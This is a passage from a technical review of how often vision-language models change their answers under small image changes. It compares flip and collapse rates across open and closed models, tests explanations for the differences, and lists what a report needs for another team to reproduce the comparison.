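LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B has the lowest overlay flip rate in the first table, 7.6%, but its accuracy of 33.0% is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A model that ignored the image and answered from the wording of the question would have about the same accuracy and never flip when the image changed. Weak use of the image may therefore explain much of the 0.5B model's stability. This explanation is less convincing for LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which flips on 8.7% of overlays but is right 55.9% of the time.

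*VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing control with 687 pairs of images in which a small edit, such as adding an object or changing a printed number, changes the correct answer to the same question. Among the pairs where a model gets at least one image right, the collapse rate is the share where it gives the same answer to both. A model that ignored every image would have a flip rate of zero under harmless changes and a collapse rate of 100%.

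The collapse rate fell only slightly with model size, from 52.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B to 51.4% for the 32B model and 47.7% for the 235B model. It was 13.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, 7.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 5.8% for GPT-5.5. A model that answers at random would also change its answer often, so a low collapse rate does not by itself show that a model is accurate. Kimi K2.6 had the lowest rate, 2.9%, but was right on both images in only 41.6% of pairs, compared with 78.6% for GPT-5.5.

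The next table lists a test for each explanation of why a larger model flips more often than a smaller one.

| Explanation | Measurement | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The boundary is more fragile | Input distance and normalised margin | Both are smaller in the larger model |
| The boundary is only sharper | Clean margins and score shifts | Both grow by the same factor, which leaves the extra flips unexplained |
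| The larger model reads overlays better | Copying out the text, and the same message in the prompt | The gap appears only when the message is on the image |
| The models resize images differently | A shift matched as a fraction of the resized image | The gap disappears |
| The scoring method favours one model | Flips in option letters or written answers | The gap disappears |
| The smaller model hardly uses the image | Removing the image, and pairs with different correct answers | The smaller model usually keeps its answer |

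More than one row may apply. Gemma's empty-box results on SEED-Bench already suggest a general instability, and measuring input distances for both model sizes would show whether it extends to small pixel changes.

### Closed models

In the exposure test by Jung and colleagues, the flip rate was 9.6% for GPT-5.5, 21.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 47.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B. GPT-5.5's rate corresponds to 41 flips, which implies about 427 images, so the rate must be an image vulnerability (the share of images on which at least one of the 15 exposure shifts changed the answer) rather than an instance flip rate (the share of single shifts that changed it). GPT-5.5's instance flip rate could be anywhere from 0.6%, if each of the 41 images flipped once, to 9.6%, if each flipped under all 15 shifts.

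If a model gave a different answer on 1.6% of calls, independently and with no change to the image, about 21.7% of images would show at least one flip in 15 tries. Jung and colleagues used deterministic decoding "where available" and do not appear to have repeated the clean images for the closed models. For the open models, repeating one complete setting reproduced all 1,040 outputs exactly. The comparison may therefore understate how much more stable the closed models are than the open ones, and random variation could account for some of the gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude.

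The two models' answers tended to flip on the same questions. Of GPT-5.5's 41 flips, 31 were on images that also flipped Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with about 20 expected if the two models' flips were unrelated. The overlap is unlikely to be pure chance, but it could still come from sampling noise, which would also change answers most often on questions where the top answers are nearly tied.

An open model can be as stable as a closed one. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026) changed the order of MRI images and asked where a lesion was. Reversing the order of contrast-enhanced images changed the answer in 10.0% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 18.4% for Qwen3-VL-32B and 22.1% for GPT-5.4. The percentages imply fewer than 100 cases per model, too few to tell whether Qwen3-VL-32B is more stable than GPT-5.4. In another part of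 the test, three random orders gave GPT-5.4 flip rates of 5.6%, 8.9% and 11.1%, so the measured rate can differ by a factor of two depending on the order used.

Combining repeated answers can also hide instability. In *Evaluating the Semantic-to-Geometric Gap in Adversarial Defenses Against Vision-Language Model-Based Plagiarism* (2026), perturbing a set of logic diagrams raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's majority-vote accuracy from 90% to 100% but lowered its strict consistency over repeated runs from 90% to 70%.

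Comparable flip rates do not seem to exist yet for these models' successors. An evaluator who needs them will have to run the test, making 15 calls on the clean image for every 15 on perturbed images.

### What a report must state

Another team can repeat a comparison only if the report gives the following details:

- **Models and settings.** The report should give the exact version, the date of any API calls, the numerical precision, the temperature, the reasoning mode and the limit on output length. Small numerical differences matter near a tie. Jung and colleagues found that steering directions agreeing to within a millionth could still change their combined score by several points.
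- **Questions.** It should list the question identifiers, the rule for choosing them and each model's clean accuracy. It should also say how the team checked that the correct answers survived the perturbation.
- **Prompt and scoring.** These include the full prompt, the order of the options and the method of extracting an answer. If the report gives margins, it should name the two options and say whether the scores are for letters or text, how it corrected for length and how much probability the options received in total.
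- **Perturbations.** The report needs the strength, random seeds and number of versions per image, and it should say whether the change came before or after resizing. Wani and colleagues give 47.1% as the share of images flipped by any perturbation for Gemma-3-4B and 37.6% for Qwen3-VL-2B. The Gemma figure includes the random-character and empty-box overlays, so it covers about 30 versions per image instead of 24.
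- **The flip rule.** The report should say whether it counts inputs or images, and whether it divides by all questions or only those first answered correctly. For the strongest upsampling, Saxena and colleagues give Qwen3-VL-8B a harmful flip rate of 36.3% in one place and 32.4% in another. The two figures fit if the first divides by the questions answered correctly and the second by all questions.
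- **Noise and uncertainty.** Each model needs a flip rate for repeated clean inputs. Differences between models need confidence intervals that resample whole images and keep both models' answers together.
- **Individual results.** A file with every answer, and every option score where available, lets others apply a different flip rule or restrict the comparison to jointly correct questions without running the models again.
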